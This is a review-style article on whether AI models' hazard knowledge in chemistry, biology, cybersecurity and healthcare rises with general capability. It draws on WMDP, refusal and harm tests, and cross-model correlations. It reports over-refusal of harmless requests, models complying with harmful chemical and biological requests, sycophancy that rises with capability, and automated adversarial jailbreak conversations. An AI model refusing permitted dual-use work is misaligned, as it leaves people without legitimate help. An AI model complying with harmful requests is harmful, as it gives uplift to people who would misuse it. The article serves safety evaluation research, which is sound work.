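# Hazard knowledge and general capability in AI safety evaluation: do they rise together across chemistry, coding and healthcare?

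## What knowledge tests, refusal tests and harm tests measure

Large language models are AI systems that learn from enormous collections of text to answer questions, hold conversations and write computer code. Much of that text is scientific or technical, so the models learn chemistry, biology, medicine and computer security. Some of that knowledge is *hazard knowledge*, meaning it could help someone cause serious harm in a particular field, such as chemistry or cybersecurity. *General capability* is the ability reflected in good scores across many unrelated tests, such as mathematics problems, reading comprehension and medical exams. The question is whether the two rise together and, if they do, whether harm follows.

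That question bundles three claims:

1. Hazard knowledge rises with general capability.
2. Safe behaviour does not rise with general capability automatically.
3. Real harm follows from the extra knowledge, from the lagging behaviour, or from both.

Evidence about what a model knows does not show how it will behave, and evidence about either does not show whether people will be harmed. For example, a model might know a great deal of hazardous chemistry but decline every request for it, or it might answer every request but be of little use to an attacker who has no laboratory.

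### Dual-use knowledge and safeguards

Most of the facts that could make a model dangerous are *dual-use*, meaning they are useful for both beneficial and harmful purposes, so researchers cannot simply count the dangerous facts a model knows. *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety paper that announced a test of hazard knowledge, gives cybersecurity as its example. Someone who knows how attackers work can break into a system, or can find its weak points and fix them first. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for this reason that refusing by topic is too crude for cybersecurity, and proposes judging each request on several dimensions relevant to the balance between attack and defence.

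Developers mostly rely on *general safety training*, which uses examples of many everyday kinds of harm to train a model to decline or handle harmful requests. This creates a *model-level safeguard*, a protection within the model itself. A *system-level safeguard* is a protection around the model, such as a classifier that blocks requests or answers. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) groups such classifiers by whether they run before or after the model. A classifier that runs before the model checks only the request and can block it before the model processes it. One that runs after the model checks the request and answer together, and the answer can reveal harm in a request that looked innocent on its own.

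If a chatbot withholds an answer, the model may have declined or a filter may have intervened. Users notice little difference, but evaluators have to distinguish the two because anyone who runs the same model without the filter loses its protection. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, counts an error message or an empty output as a system-level refusal, and generated text that turns the request down as a model-level refusal.

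A model can also be too cautious. *Over-refusal* means declining a harmless request, which is an easy mistake with dual-use material. When the task is to describe an image with risky content, *DUAL-Bench* (2025) offers an alternative it calls safe completion, in which the model completes the harmless task and warns about the danger. The benchmark treats a flat refusal in the same situation as having no utility.

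### Harm by misuse and harm by error

*Harm by misuse* is harm that a person does deliberately with the model's help. *Harm by error* is harm that results when a well-meaning user relies on a wrong, incomplete or insecure answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly classifies cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks as malicious use, and reliability problems as malfunctions.

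In every field, some users ask for help doing harm, and others make harmless requests but get unsafe answers. In chemistry, a pupil who wants to empty the school hall might ask for a stink-bomb recipe, while a cleaner might ask how far to dilute a detergent and get the wrong ratio. In coding, one person might ask for a fake login page to steal passwords, while another might ask for a real one and get code with a security hole. In healthcare, an employee might ask for help forging a doctor's note, while a parent might ask how often a child can take a cough syrup and get an answer that leaves out the age limit.

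The cleaner, the honest programmer and the parent all need a model that knows more, and refusal would not help them much. But more knowledge also makes a model more useful to the forger or the password thief, and in those cases refusal does help prevent harm. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents but could cause more harm if someone uses them maliciously. A single "safety score" that mixes misuse with error could therefore hold steady while one kind of harm grew and the other shrank.

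### Three kinds of test

A *knowledge test* is a benchmark that scores whether a model answers questions correctly, regardless of whether it should answer them. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring rule, so that researchers can compare models.) Knowledge tests are usually multiple choice. In the standard procedure, evaluators show the model a question with four lettered options and record which letter it rates most probable, so the model doesn't have to write a sentence and has little opportunity to refuse. Refusals are rare even where they are possible. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that, of four open models given hazard questions, only gpt-oss-120b refused any, at 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions. A model can therefore score very well on a knowledge test and still refuse questions on the same subject in conversation.

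A *refusal test* is a benchmark that scores whether a model declines harmful requests. It measures behaviour, which is less stable than knowledge. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) reports that rewording a dual-use request can flip a model from a safe reply to an unsafe one. It also examined why each model answered some dual-use requests unsafely. In some cases the model failed to recognise the risk, and in others it recognised the risk but did not keep the answer safe while writing it. Models with similar overall rates could have quite different mixes of these failures, so models with equal refusal scores may need different fixes.

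A refusal rate also doesn't measure how usable a model's answers are when it complies. Suppose two models each receive 100 harmful requests. One refuses 98 and gives two complete, accurate, usable answers. The other refuses 60 and gives 40 answers too vague or mistaken for anyone to act on. The first model scores much higher on the refusal test, though it may well be more dangerous. A refusal test that contains only harmful requests also cannot detect over-refusal, because a model that declined everything would get full marks.

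*Harm tests* assess the effects a model's reply could have. Some have experts grade how much damage an answer would do if a person acted on it, and some check whether code from the model contains a security hole. Others are trials with volunteers that measure *uplift*, which is how much better people do a task with a model's help than without it. Harm tests give the most direct evidence about real harm, but they don't observe it, since no responsible researcher lets a serious injury or attack take place. They are also narrow. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, object that evaluations of complete attack scenarios cover only a few specific routes to harm, so a model's poor performance on them does not show that it is safe on the others.

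Developers combine these types of test when they have to reach a verdict on risk. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) assesses biological weapons risk using knowledge tests, tests of multi-step tasks, refusal tests and evidence on human uplift. It concludes that Beam's added contribution to the risk is immaterial compared with that of models whose weights anyone can already download. This judgement about marginal harm depends as much on which models are already available as on Beam itself. The same knowledge score would have supported a more worrying conclusion if no comparable model had been available.

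### The WMDP benchmark

For chemistry, the same developers used part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public knowledge test from 2024. Its questions cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Each has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, built WMDP with the data company Scale AI and a consortium of more than twenty academic institutions, technical consultants and industry partners.

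Li and colleagues report that, for each field, experts first drew up a threat model, an account of the stages an attacker would have to go through, and then wrote questions about what the attacker would need to know along the way. In chemistry, the stages run from obtaining materials to deployment. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

The test is called a "proxy" because it asks about knowledge that is a precursor, a neighbour or a component of the most dangerous knowledge. Publishing questions and answers about the dangerous knowledge itself would help attackers. Similarly, an examiner who could not publish plans for clocks might test whether a student could build one by asking about filing metal (a precursor), repairing watches (a neighbour) and cutting gears (a component). The writers dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive, had two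 further experts screen each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and took legal advice on US export controls.

The public questions are a useful proxy only if scores on them track knowledge of more sensitive material. To check this for biology, the researchers used a private test of 122 questions they had removed as too sensitive to publish. The model Zephyr-7B scored about the same on the private and public questions, both before and after the researchers applied "unlearning", a method for removing knowledge from a model. This is decent evidence that the public biology questions are a good proxy, but the same may not hold for the chemistry and cybersecurity questions, for which the paper reports no such comparison.

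Sources give different sizes for WMDP because it changed. The launch announcement gives 4,157 questions, while later versions of the paper give 3,668. The maintainers posted a revised set on 23 April 2024. According to their notice, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, they corrected formatting and text-encoding problems and removed some cybersecurity questions whose length made evaluation awkward. They also removed some biology questions that had too little dual-use potential, crediting people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI for that change.

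| Field | At launch | After revision | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1,520 | 1,273 | 247 |
| Cybersecurity | 2,225 | 1,987 | 238 |
| Chemical security | 412 | 408 | 4 |
| Total | 4,157 | 3,668 | 489 |

Scores from before and after the revision are thus not strictly comparable, least of all in biology, where about one question in six disappeared.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but that a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, since it may be unable to combine the pieces into a working plan. The second claim seems right, and *Deep Ignorance* (2025) provides a further reason for it. It reports an experiment in which three models saw only the answer options for the 1,273 biology questions. All three picked the correct option on 405 of them (31.81%), so a substantial part of a high score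 can come from cues in the wording of the options.

A low WMDP score is evidence of missing knowledge only if no safeguard is changing the model's answers. *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023) presents SciGuard, a protective system around GPT-4. Its designers told it to pick an option at random whenever a question might involve harmful information or hazardous substances. Accuracy on chemistry questions fell from 69% to 43%, even though GPT-4's underlying knowledge had not changed. Accuracy on a sample of 200 general-knowledge questions went from 83.5% to 85.5%.

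Another objection is that knowledge hardly matters, because the real obstacle to building a weapon is getting equipment and materials. Li and colleagues reply, for biology, that laboratory automation and outsourcing may lower this obstacle, that some knowledge helps people get around it, and that knowledge of worse threats raises the expected damage even if the obstacle remains. These are reasons to keep measuring knowledge, but they do not show how much harm a given score implies. Li and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice questions cannot show whether a model would give useful help during an attack. WMDP has no section on clinical care and does not test whether a model writes secure code, so it provides almost no evidence about harm from a model's errors.

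### Rank correlation

To find out whether hazard knowledge rises with general capability, researchers compare many models. They give each model a *capability score*, one number that summarises its results on many general tests, then compare the order of the models on that score with their order on another test. Ren and colleagues use Spearman's *rank correlation* to measure how closely the two orderings agree. It is +1 for identical orderings, −1 for exactly reversed orderings and near 0 for unrelated ones.

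The calculation is short. For each model, take the difference *d* between its two ranks, square it, and add up the squares. With *n* models and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1)).

This invented example ranks five models separately by capability, hazard knowledge and how many harmful requests they refuse. Rank 1 is the highest on each measure.

| Invented model | Capability rank | Knowledge rank | *d*² (capability and knowledge) | Refusal rank | *d*² (capability and refusal) |
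|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Sum | | | 2 | | 22 |

With five models, *n* × (*n*² − 1) is 5 × 24 = 120. For capability and knowledge, ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/120 = 1 − 0.1 = +0.9. For capability and refusal, ρ = 1 − (6 × 22)/120 = 1 − 1.1 = −0.1. The more capable of these imaginary models nearly always have more hazardous knowledge, but capability is almost unrelated to how often they refuse. Real models would show roughly this pattern if the claims about knowledge and behaviour were both true.

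The sign of the correlation depends on which direction the benchmark is scored. Ren and colleagues rescore every safety benchmark so that higher means safer. More hazard knowledge then lowers the score, so the +0.9 above would become −0.9 with the same underlying results.

A high rank correlation across only five models could also be due to chance. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, and five of those give +0.9 or more, so chance alone would produce a result this strong about once in 24 tries. Ranks also leave out the size of the gaps between models. On WMDP's chemistry questions, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives 76.5% for Llama 4 Maverick and 73.3% for gpt-oss-120b, each with a margin of error of more than four points. A ranking puts one model a full place above the other, although the data hardly separate them. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026)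 audited twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and found that badly written questions tend to lower accuracy and change the rankings by more than chance would.

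## Why hazard might rise with capability, and why safety training might miss specialised harms

A rank correlation can show that hazard knowledge and general capability rise together, but not why. The reason determines whether a developer could build a very capable model that lacks hazard knowledge.

### Shared knowledge and a common dimension

The simplest explanation is that reasoning, like factual knowledge, is dual-use. For example, the planning needed for a long software repair would also help with a long break-in to a computer system. If this is right, ordinary training in chemistry will raise a model's hazard score in chemistry even if nobody wants it to. The effect should be largest where hazardous knowledge is close to what students and professionals learn, and smallest where it consists of obscure facts that rarely appear in public text.

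A statistical argument supports the same conclusion. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a post from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applies principal component analysis to benchmark results. This method finds the weighted sum of scores, called the first component, that accounts for as much of the variance between models as possible. If benchmarks measured unrelated abilities, no single sum would account for much. In Epoch AI's data, the first component accounts for about half of the variance and all its weights are positive, so a model that scores high on it tends to do well on all the benchmarks.

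Other analyses find an even larger share. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts it at 90% for 19 models and five benchmarks. The share depends on which models and tests are included. Part of it also arises because newer models are better at nearly everything, but when Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component still explained 77%.

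The benchmarks with the most weight in Epoch AI's component cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and science, and none of them tests hazard knowledge, so applying the argument to hazard is an extrapolation. It is a modest one for knowledge tests, because a multiple-choice question about hazardous chemistry looks much like any other chemistry exam question, so scores should follow the common dimension. The argument gives no reason to expect the same of refusal tests.

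### The deep and contingent readings

Epoch AI offers two readings of the common dimension. In the "deep" reading, a single ability governs how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can raise only that ability, and doing so improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" reading, models have many separate abilities, and each needs its own training. Scores rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers pay to train them.

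Benchmark scores would look roughly the same under either reading, so Epoch AI turns to other evidence. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else, which fits the contingent reading. Early language models fit the deep reading, because they learned only to predict the next word of web text and still overtook specialised systems at many language tasks. Epoch AI also found a weaker second component, on which Anthropic's Claude models scored highest. These models were good at tasks that involve operating a computer but less good at vision and advanced mathematics. This matches Anthropic's focus on coding, so Epoch AI counts it as slight evidence for the contingent reading.

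Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) treats the question as still open. It notes that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that they probably never trained on, which suggests that some skills do spread. Krakauer's results are also mixed. After he removed the common factor, scores on hard mathematics still correlated with scores on hard science questions, and simple arithmetic with coding. The first component's share also fell from 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among four released after reasoning models arrived. Four models are far too few to establish a trend, but if abilities are separating, a capability score will predict hazard knowledge less well for new models than for old ones.

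Epoch AI does not apply its readings to hazard knowledge, but they imply different consequences for removing it. If the contingent reading is right, a developer could leave hazardous material out of training and lose little else. Hazard scores would also follow commercial priorities, so a company that concentrated on coding would produce models that scored higher on cyberattacks than on dangerous chemistry. If the deep reading is right, a capable enough model would infer much of what its developer had left out. Reducing its hazard score to chance would mean damaging the underlying ability, which would also lower its general scores.

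Both predictions have exceptions. Removing hazardous knowledge could work for facts that nobody could deduce, even if one ability drives everything else. A very able student who misses a lecture can reconstruct an argument from the rest of the course, but not a list of arbitrary names. Removal could also do damage even if abilities are separate, because hazardous and harmless chemistry share many facts. That damage might not show up in average general scores, so removal experiments need to test neighbouring subjects in particular.

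### Five reasons safety training might fall short

Neither reading implies that a model behaves more safely as it learns more. *SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a refusal test for six scientific fields, argues that safety training has to keep pace with the knowledge and reasoning that larger models gain. General safety training might fail to do so in specialised fields for five reasons, which predict different failures.

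Safety training may include few examples of specialised harms. A model may see thousands of requests for insults or stolen passwords but hardly any for falsified laboratory records. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) found a similar gap in the collection it audited, which had no self-harm examples in Hausa, a major West African language. *SafePro* (2026), which tests AI agents on harmful professional tasks, describes those tasks as more complex than the ones in earlier agent safety tests and from a different domain.

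It is harder to show that such gaps cause unsafe behaviour. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, left copyright requests out of their safety test because their models handled them badly, which they suspect was due to a lack of good training examples. But larger models with full safety training also did badly on those requests, so scarcity may not be the whole explanation. If scarcity is the main cause, refusal should be weakest in the fields with the fewest examples, and adding specialised examples should bring it much closer to the level in other fields.

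Safety training might teach a model to react to words such as "kill" or "steal" instead of to the harm itself. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports a test in which researchers trained models on 256 harmful requests, with responses that explained what was wrong with each request. For each version of the training set, they chose one word and added an explicit refusal only to the responses to requests containing it. They then gave the models 250 harmless requests that contained such words. The models complied less often when a request contained the word chosen for their own training, while their compliance with other requests hardly changed.

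This shows that a word can trigger a refusal, but the experiment measured only over-refusal. In specialised fields, the worry is that a harmful request in technical language may contain no such word. To test this, Jiang and colleagues took terms that regulators classify as hazardous and looked up synonyms, formulas and trade names that only a specialist would recognise. If warning words matter, models should refuse the same harmful request less often when it is worded technically. But a weak model might not understand the technical version, so a fair comparison has to check whether its answers are usable as well as whether it refuses.

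Some requests are harmful only because they break a rule that outsiders don't know. For law alone, *Poly-Guard* (2025) lists 75 risk categories, including improper billing and breach of confidentiality, and 200 safety rules from bar associations and other legal bodies. In *Medical Malice*, D'addario (2025) makes a similar argument about medical codes and local law. In *Child Safety in Generative AI*, Kong (2026) observes that regulatory standards and experts' guidelines have received comparatively little attention in safety evaluation.

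Whether other requests are proper depends on who makes them. A nurse treating a patient and a curious colleague may use the same words to ask how to open that patient's file, but the request is routine from the nurse and improper from the colleague. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the problem this causes for refusal training in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper from OpenAI. The training teaches a model to judge the intent behind a request and then either comply fully or refuse outright, so a request that shows no sign of bad intent may get a full answer. They add that most high-risk biology questions are dual-use.

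Misjudging people also leads models to refuse harmless requests. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) studied mental health conversations with chatbots and found that many users felt wrongly treated as a risk. Some wanted the model to ask a clarifying question before refusing. If missing context is the problem, models should both refuse safe requests and answer harmful ones, and reliable information about the user should reduce both errors. Adding more obviously harmful requests to safety training would then not help much.

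Refusing harmful requests does not prevent harm from a wrong answer to a harmless question. Yuan and colleagues propose training that judges the answer instead of the request. Their method scores each answer from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, then multiplies the two scores, so an answer that scores 0 for safety gets 0 overall, however helpful it is. This suits dual-use requests better, but the safety score measures whether an answer follows a content policy. A wrong dilution ratio in an otherwise permitted answer would not lower that score unless the policy covered accuracy.

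Safety training could still reduce harmful errors a little if it made models more willing to admit ignorance. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that safety refusals and refusals for lack of knowledge share part of their internal structure. A classifier trained to detect safety refusals also detected knowledge refusals fairly well, and better than the reverse. This shows what researchers can read from a model's internal activity, but not that safety training reduces mistakes. Greater willingness to admit ignorance also wouldn't prevent errors that a model makes confidently. Harm from errors should therefore fall mainly as models become more knowledgeable and careful, and a high refusal rate should be weak evidence of that.

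People or other models grade a model's answers during training and testing, and a grader who doesn't know the field may miss what makes an answer dangerous. In one evaluation, Yuan and colleagues recruited reviewers with a strong record on "knowledge-worker tasks" and asked them to judge safety without seeing OpenAI's policy, because they wanted an independent view closer to the general public's. This approach works for many everyday harms, but a good general reader may not notice that one ordinary-looking detail turns a vague chemistry answer into a usable one.

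Expert grading is also uncommon in the tests. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark covering twelve disciplines, lists most of the five earlier science benchmarks it compares itself with as lacking expert labels. Non-experts could also err in the other direction by marking technical-sounding nonsense as dangerous. If expertise matters, specialists should disagree with other graders more often about technical answers than about everyday ones. Where training relied on non-expert graders, the model would have learned their mistakes.

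### The case for carry-over

These arguments assume that a model learns about each kind of harm more or less separately. It might instead have one shared representation of harmfulness. Safety training would then only need to connect refusal to that representation, and a model that learned to refuse common harms would also refuse rare ones. More capable models might even refuse harmful requests more reliably in specialised fields, because they would be better at recognising harm in technical language.

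There is some evidence for a shared signal. Researchers can take the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, which they call a direction. They can then add this direction to the model's activity on a harmless request and see what changes. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful. Further training that made models accept harmful instructions barely changed the harmfulness signal. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also found that different kinds of harmful answer rely on some of the same parts of a model.

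A model may have a shared signal for harm and still not refuse all harms equally. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* found several independent directions that control refusal, so training on everyday harms might strengthen some and neglect others. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied three models and eleven categories of harm. They subtracted the general harm signal from each category's signal and tested the remainder. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the remainder for hate, harassment and violence increased how often the model judged harmless requests harmful by 60.6 percentage points, yet it refused only 1.0% of them. The remainder for illegal activity raised harmful judgements by only 5.1 points but led the model to refuse 7.1% of requests. A model can therefore judge a request harmful without refusing it, and the size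 of this gap varies by type of harm. However, most of the remainders strengthened the general harm signal later in the model's processing, which suggests that the specific and shared signals work together.

Del Pinal and colleagues tested carry-over more directly. They started with a version of Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, that had been trained to be helpful but had no safety training. They then trained some copies on 500 safety examples covering many kinds of harm, and others on 500 examples about harassment only, after removing any that also involved weapons. Each group had four versions, based on different ethical principles, so the results are reported as ranges.

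| Safety examples | Harmful answers to 42 chemical and biological requests |
|---|---|
| None | 97.6% |
| Harassment only | 31.9–44.3% |
| Many kinds of harm | 7.6–13.8% |

Training models to refuse harassment prevented more than half of their harmful chemical and biological answers, which is hard to explain if models learn each harm separately. But these models still gave two to five times as many such answers as their broadly trained counterparts, which fits the shortage-of-examples argument. The gap was smaller when models were trained only on illegal activity and tested on misinformation. Harmful answers fell from 90.7% to 13.3–28.9%, compared with 3.0–24.1% after broad training.

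This is good evidence that refusal carries over to new subjects, but weaker evidence that it carries over to specialist requests. At least one of the chemical and biological requests was a plainly worded question about buying recreational drugs, which a model could recognise from everyday warning words. The grader was also a general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 4, rather than a chemist or biologist.

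## Statistical comparisons across many models

The argument from a common dimension implies that hazard knowledge will rise with general capability, but it implies nothing about refusals. Testing this requires comparing many models. Ren and colleagues made an early comparison in 2024, although hazard knowledge was not their main concern. They suspected that developers could present ordinary capability gains as safety progress, which they called "safetywashing", and wanted to know which safety benchmarks made this easy.

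### How the 2024 comparison worked

Ren and colleagues started with a benchmark matrix, *B*, with a row for each of 26 chat models and a column for each of twelve general tests. The tests included mathematics problems, logic puzzles, common-sense questions, the broad exam MMLU and the medical exam MedQA. A score of 60% can be excellent on one test and poor on another, so they normalised every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each entry then shows how many standard deviations a model scored above or below the average on that test.

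They applied principal component analysis to this matrix and kept the first component, which supplies a weight *w* for each test. A model's capability score is the weighted sum of its normalised results:

capability score of model *i* = *B*(*i*,1) × *w*(1) + *B*(*i*,2) × *w*(2) + … + *B*(*i*,12) × *w*(12).

If there were only two tests and their results rose together, each test would have a weight of about 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on the first test and two above on the second would then score 0.71 × 1 + 0.71 × 2, or about 2.1. The actual scores included 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, 1.10 for Llama-3 8B and −7.56 for the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B. The first component accounted for 70.8% of the variance, so the capability score leaves out nearly 30% of the variation between models.

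Finally, the researchers calculated each safety benchmark's rank correlation with the capability score. They did the same with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, for the 21 chat models with usable estimates. They reported correlations as percentages (87.5% means 0.875) and called anything below 40% low. For comparison, they noted that the mathematics sections of two American college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT, correlate at 81.5%.

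These data are a poor test of the claim in healthcare because the capability score includes MedQA, a medical exam. Any other medical exam would correlate with the score partly for that reason. This is less of a problem for chemistry and cybersecurity, because the twelve tests include neither WMDP nor any programming test. The choice of tests also shows how much the labels depend on the field, since knowing the answers to a medical exam counts as capability while knowing the answers to WMDP counts as danger.

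### Hazard knowledge and resistance to attack

The table gives the results for WMDP and for three sets of attacks that try to make a model comply with harmful requests.

| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biosecurity | −87.5% | −91.1% |
| WMDP, chemical security | −81.1% | −83.0% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | −86.0% | −85.7% |
| Resistance to attacks written by people | −31.4% | −15.2% |
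| Resistance to attacks written by a model | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| Resistance to attacks found by automated search | −28.4% | −9.2% |

Less knowledge counts as safer on WMDP here, so the −81.1% in chemistry means a strong positive link between capability and correct answers. For the attacks, a higher score means that more attacks failed, so the negative values mean that more capable models resisted slightly less well.

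Hazard knowledge followed capability about as closely as ordinary academic knowledge did. GPQA, which tests graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, was also outside the capability score. Its correlation with that score was 77.7%, slightly below that of the chemistry part of WMDP. The common-dimension argument predicts this similarity. Test format may also contribute to WMDP's correlation with capability, since WMDP and most of the twelve general tests are multiple choice.

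The evidence on resistance to attacks is much weaker than the evidence on hazard knowledge. If all 26 models took every test, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.91 for the correlation between capability and chemical hazard knowledge. For resistance to attacks written by people, the interval runs from −0.63 to +0.08, so resistance could decline substantially with capability or not change at all. Among the resistance results, only the interval for attacks written by a model excludes zero, and only barely. The negative correlations may also partly reflect incompetence in the weakest models, because a very weak model can fail to produce harmful content even when it doesn't refuse.

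A similar split appeared in tests of ethics. Scores on ETHICS, which asks models to recognise moral considerations in everyday situations, correlated with capability at 82.2%. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's opinion back to them, the correlation was −66.8%, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of knowledge may correlate with capability while tests of behaviour may not, but they warn against assuming this for any benchmark without measuring it.

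### Why wide samples inflate correlations

Epoch AI later compared 15 benchmarks of mathematics, coding, reasoning and other skills, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, so a model's rank on a mathematics benchmark predicts its rank on a coding benchmark nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics benchmark.

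These numbers depend heavily on which models are in the sample. Epoch AI required only five models in common for each pair of benchmarks, and some benchmarks include models released many years apart. One benchmark, which measures how long a task a model can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank those two models in the same order. Another benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, which are closer in ability, so their ranking is more likely to change from test to test.

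A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose five old models and five new ones take two tests. Every new model beats every old one on both tests, but within each group, a model's rank on one test is independent of its rank on the other. The expected rank correlation over all ten models is still about 0.76, slightly higher than Epoch AI's median, and it comes entirely from the gap between old and new models.

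The 2024 comparison has a similar weakness, because its models ranged from half a billion to well over a hundred billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Hazard knowledge probably separates the strongest few models less reliably than the figures for all 26 suggest. But the attack tests used the same wide range of models and still gave weak correlations, so range alone cannot explain why hazard knowledge tracked capability more closely than resistance to attack did.

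There is also a limit to what one capability number can predict. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and predicted the model's score as

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α* × (*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise from there. For benchmarks with more than 25 results, the formula accounted for 71% of the variation in scores on average. However, the errors again suggested that developers specialise. Several Claude models did better than predicted on a software engineering benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse.

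### Knowledge and behaviour in the same models

Separate benchmarks often cover different models, which makes it hard to compare what a model knows with what it does. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both in 12 commercial models from four developers, released between March 2023 and August 2026. Its main study covered chemistry and biology and had three parts.

The knowledge test contained 3,773 multiple-choice questions. Jin and colleagues estimated each model's ability, *θ*, from the questions it answered correctly. If a question has difficulty *b*, the chance of a correct answer is

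0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *b*))).

The 0.25 allows for guessing among four options. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a question should answer it correctly 62.5% of the time.

To measure resistance, an automated adversary held a five-round conversation with each model in each of 298 scenarios, pressing harder as it went. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, scored every conversation from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better resistance. The third part used 200 open-ended technical questions. For each answer that wasn't a refusal or empty, the judge scored severity from 0 to 100, based on qualities such as completeness and how easily someone could put the answer into practice.

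The table compares each developer's earliest and latest model in the study. It leaves out Kimi-K3, the only model from its developer.

| Models | Correct in biology | Correct in chemistry | Resistance | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku → Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.1% → 78.4% | 62.7% → 78.6% | 76.2 → 99.6 | 69.3 → 78.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81.8% → 84.6% | 71.7% → 74.3% | 60.2 → 73.3 | 74.3 → 77.1 |
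| GPT-3.5 Turbo → GPT-5.5 | 66.6% → 88.2% | 44.0% → 79.5% | 65.3 → 96.3 | 69.6 → 72.8 |

Knowledge rose in every family. Resistance also rose from each family's first model to its last, but to very different levels, with DeepSeek's best model scoring below Claude's oldest. Severity did not fall in any family.

Knowledge did not rise steadily. Claude's chemistry score fell between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, and its biology score fell between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8, although average ability across the two subjects kept rising. Jin and colleagues counted empty replies as wrong answers, so a filter that blocked replies could have lowered some of these scores. The Claude comparison also mixes progress over time with a change in model size, because Haiku is Anthropic's small model and Opus its large one.

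Most of the questions test background science, and only 304 concern hazards. Ranking the models on those 304 alone gave nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But 265 of them are chemistry questions, so this check supports the chemistry result much better than the biology result.

### Two models with equal knowledge

Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost the same average ability, differing by 0.01 on a scale where the 12 models spanned about 4.5. Claude Opus 4 scored 89.9 for resistance and DeepSeek-V3 scored 60.2, a gap of 29.7 points. Equally knowledgeable models can therefore behave differently, but the size of this gap is weaker evidence about training than it seems.

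About two-thirds of Claude Opus 4's turns were empty, which suggests that a filter outside the model had removed its replies. Jin and colleagues gave these turns nearly full marks. When they counted only scenarios with at least one visible reply, Claude Opus 4 fell to 72.8 while DeepSeek-V3, which had no empty turns, stayed at 60.2, so the gap shrank to 12.6 points. Some of those scenarios still contained empty turns, so this comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the models' own safeguards. Claude Opus 4 scored 69.4 in the 76 scenarios with no empty turns, but those scenarios may not be typical.

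The filter does not explain every high score. Kimi-K3 scored 95.8 with only 2.3% of its turns empty, so it must have resisted mostly through its own replies. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8 also kept scores above 98 on scenarios with visible replies. Still, across the 12 models, the rank correlation between resistance and the share of empty turns was 0.935, so ranking them by resistance gives nearly the same order as ranking them by how often they returned nothing.

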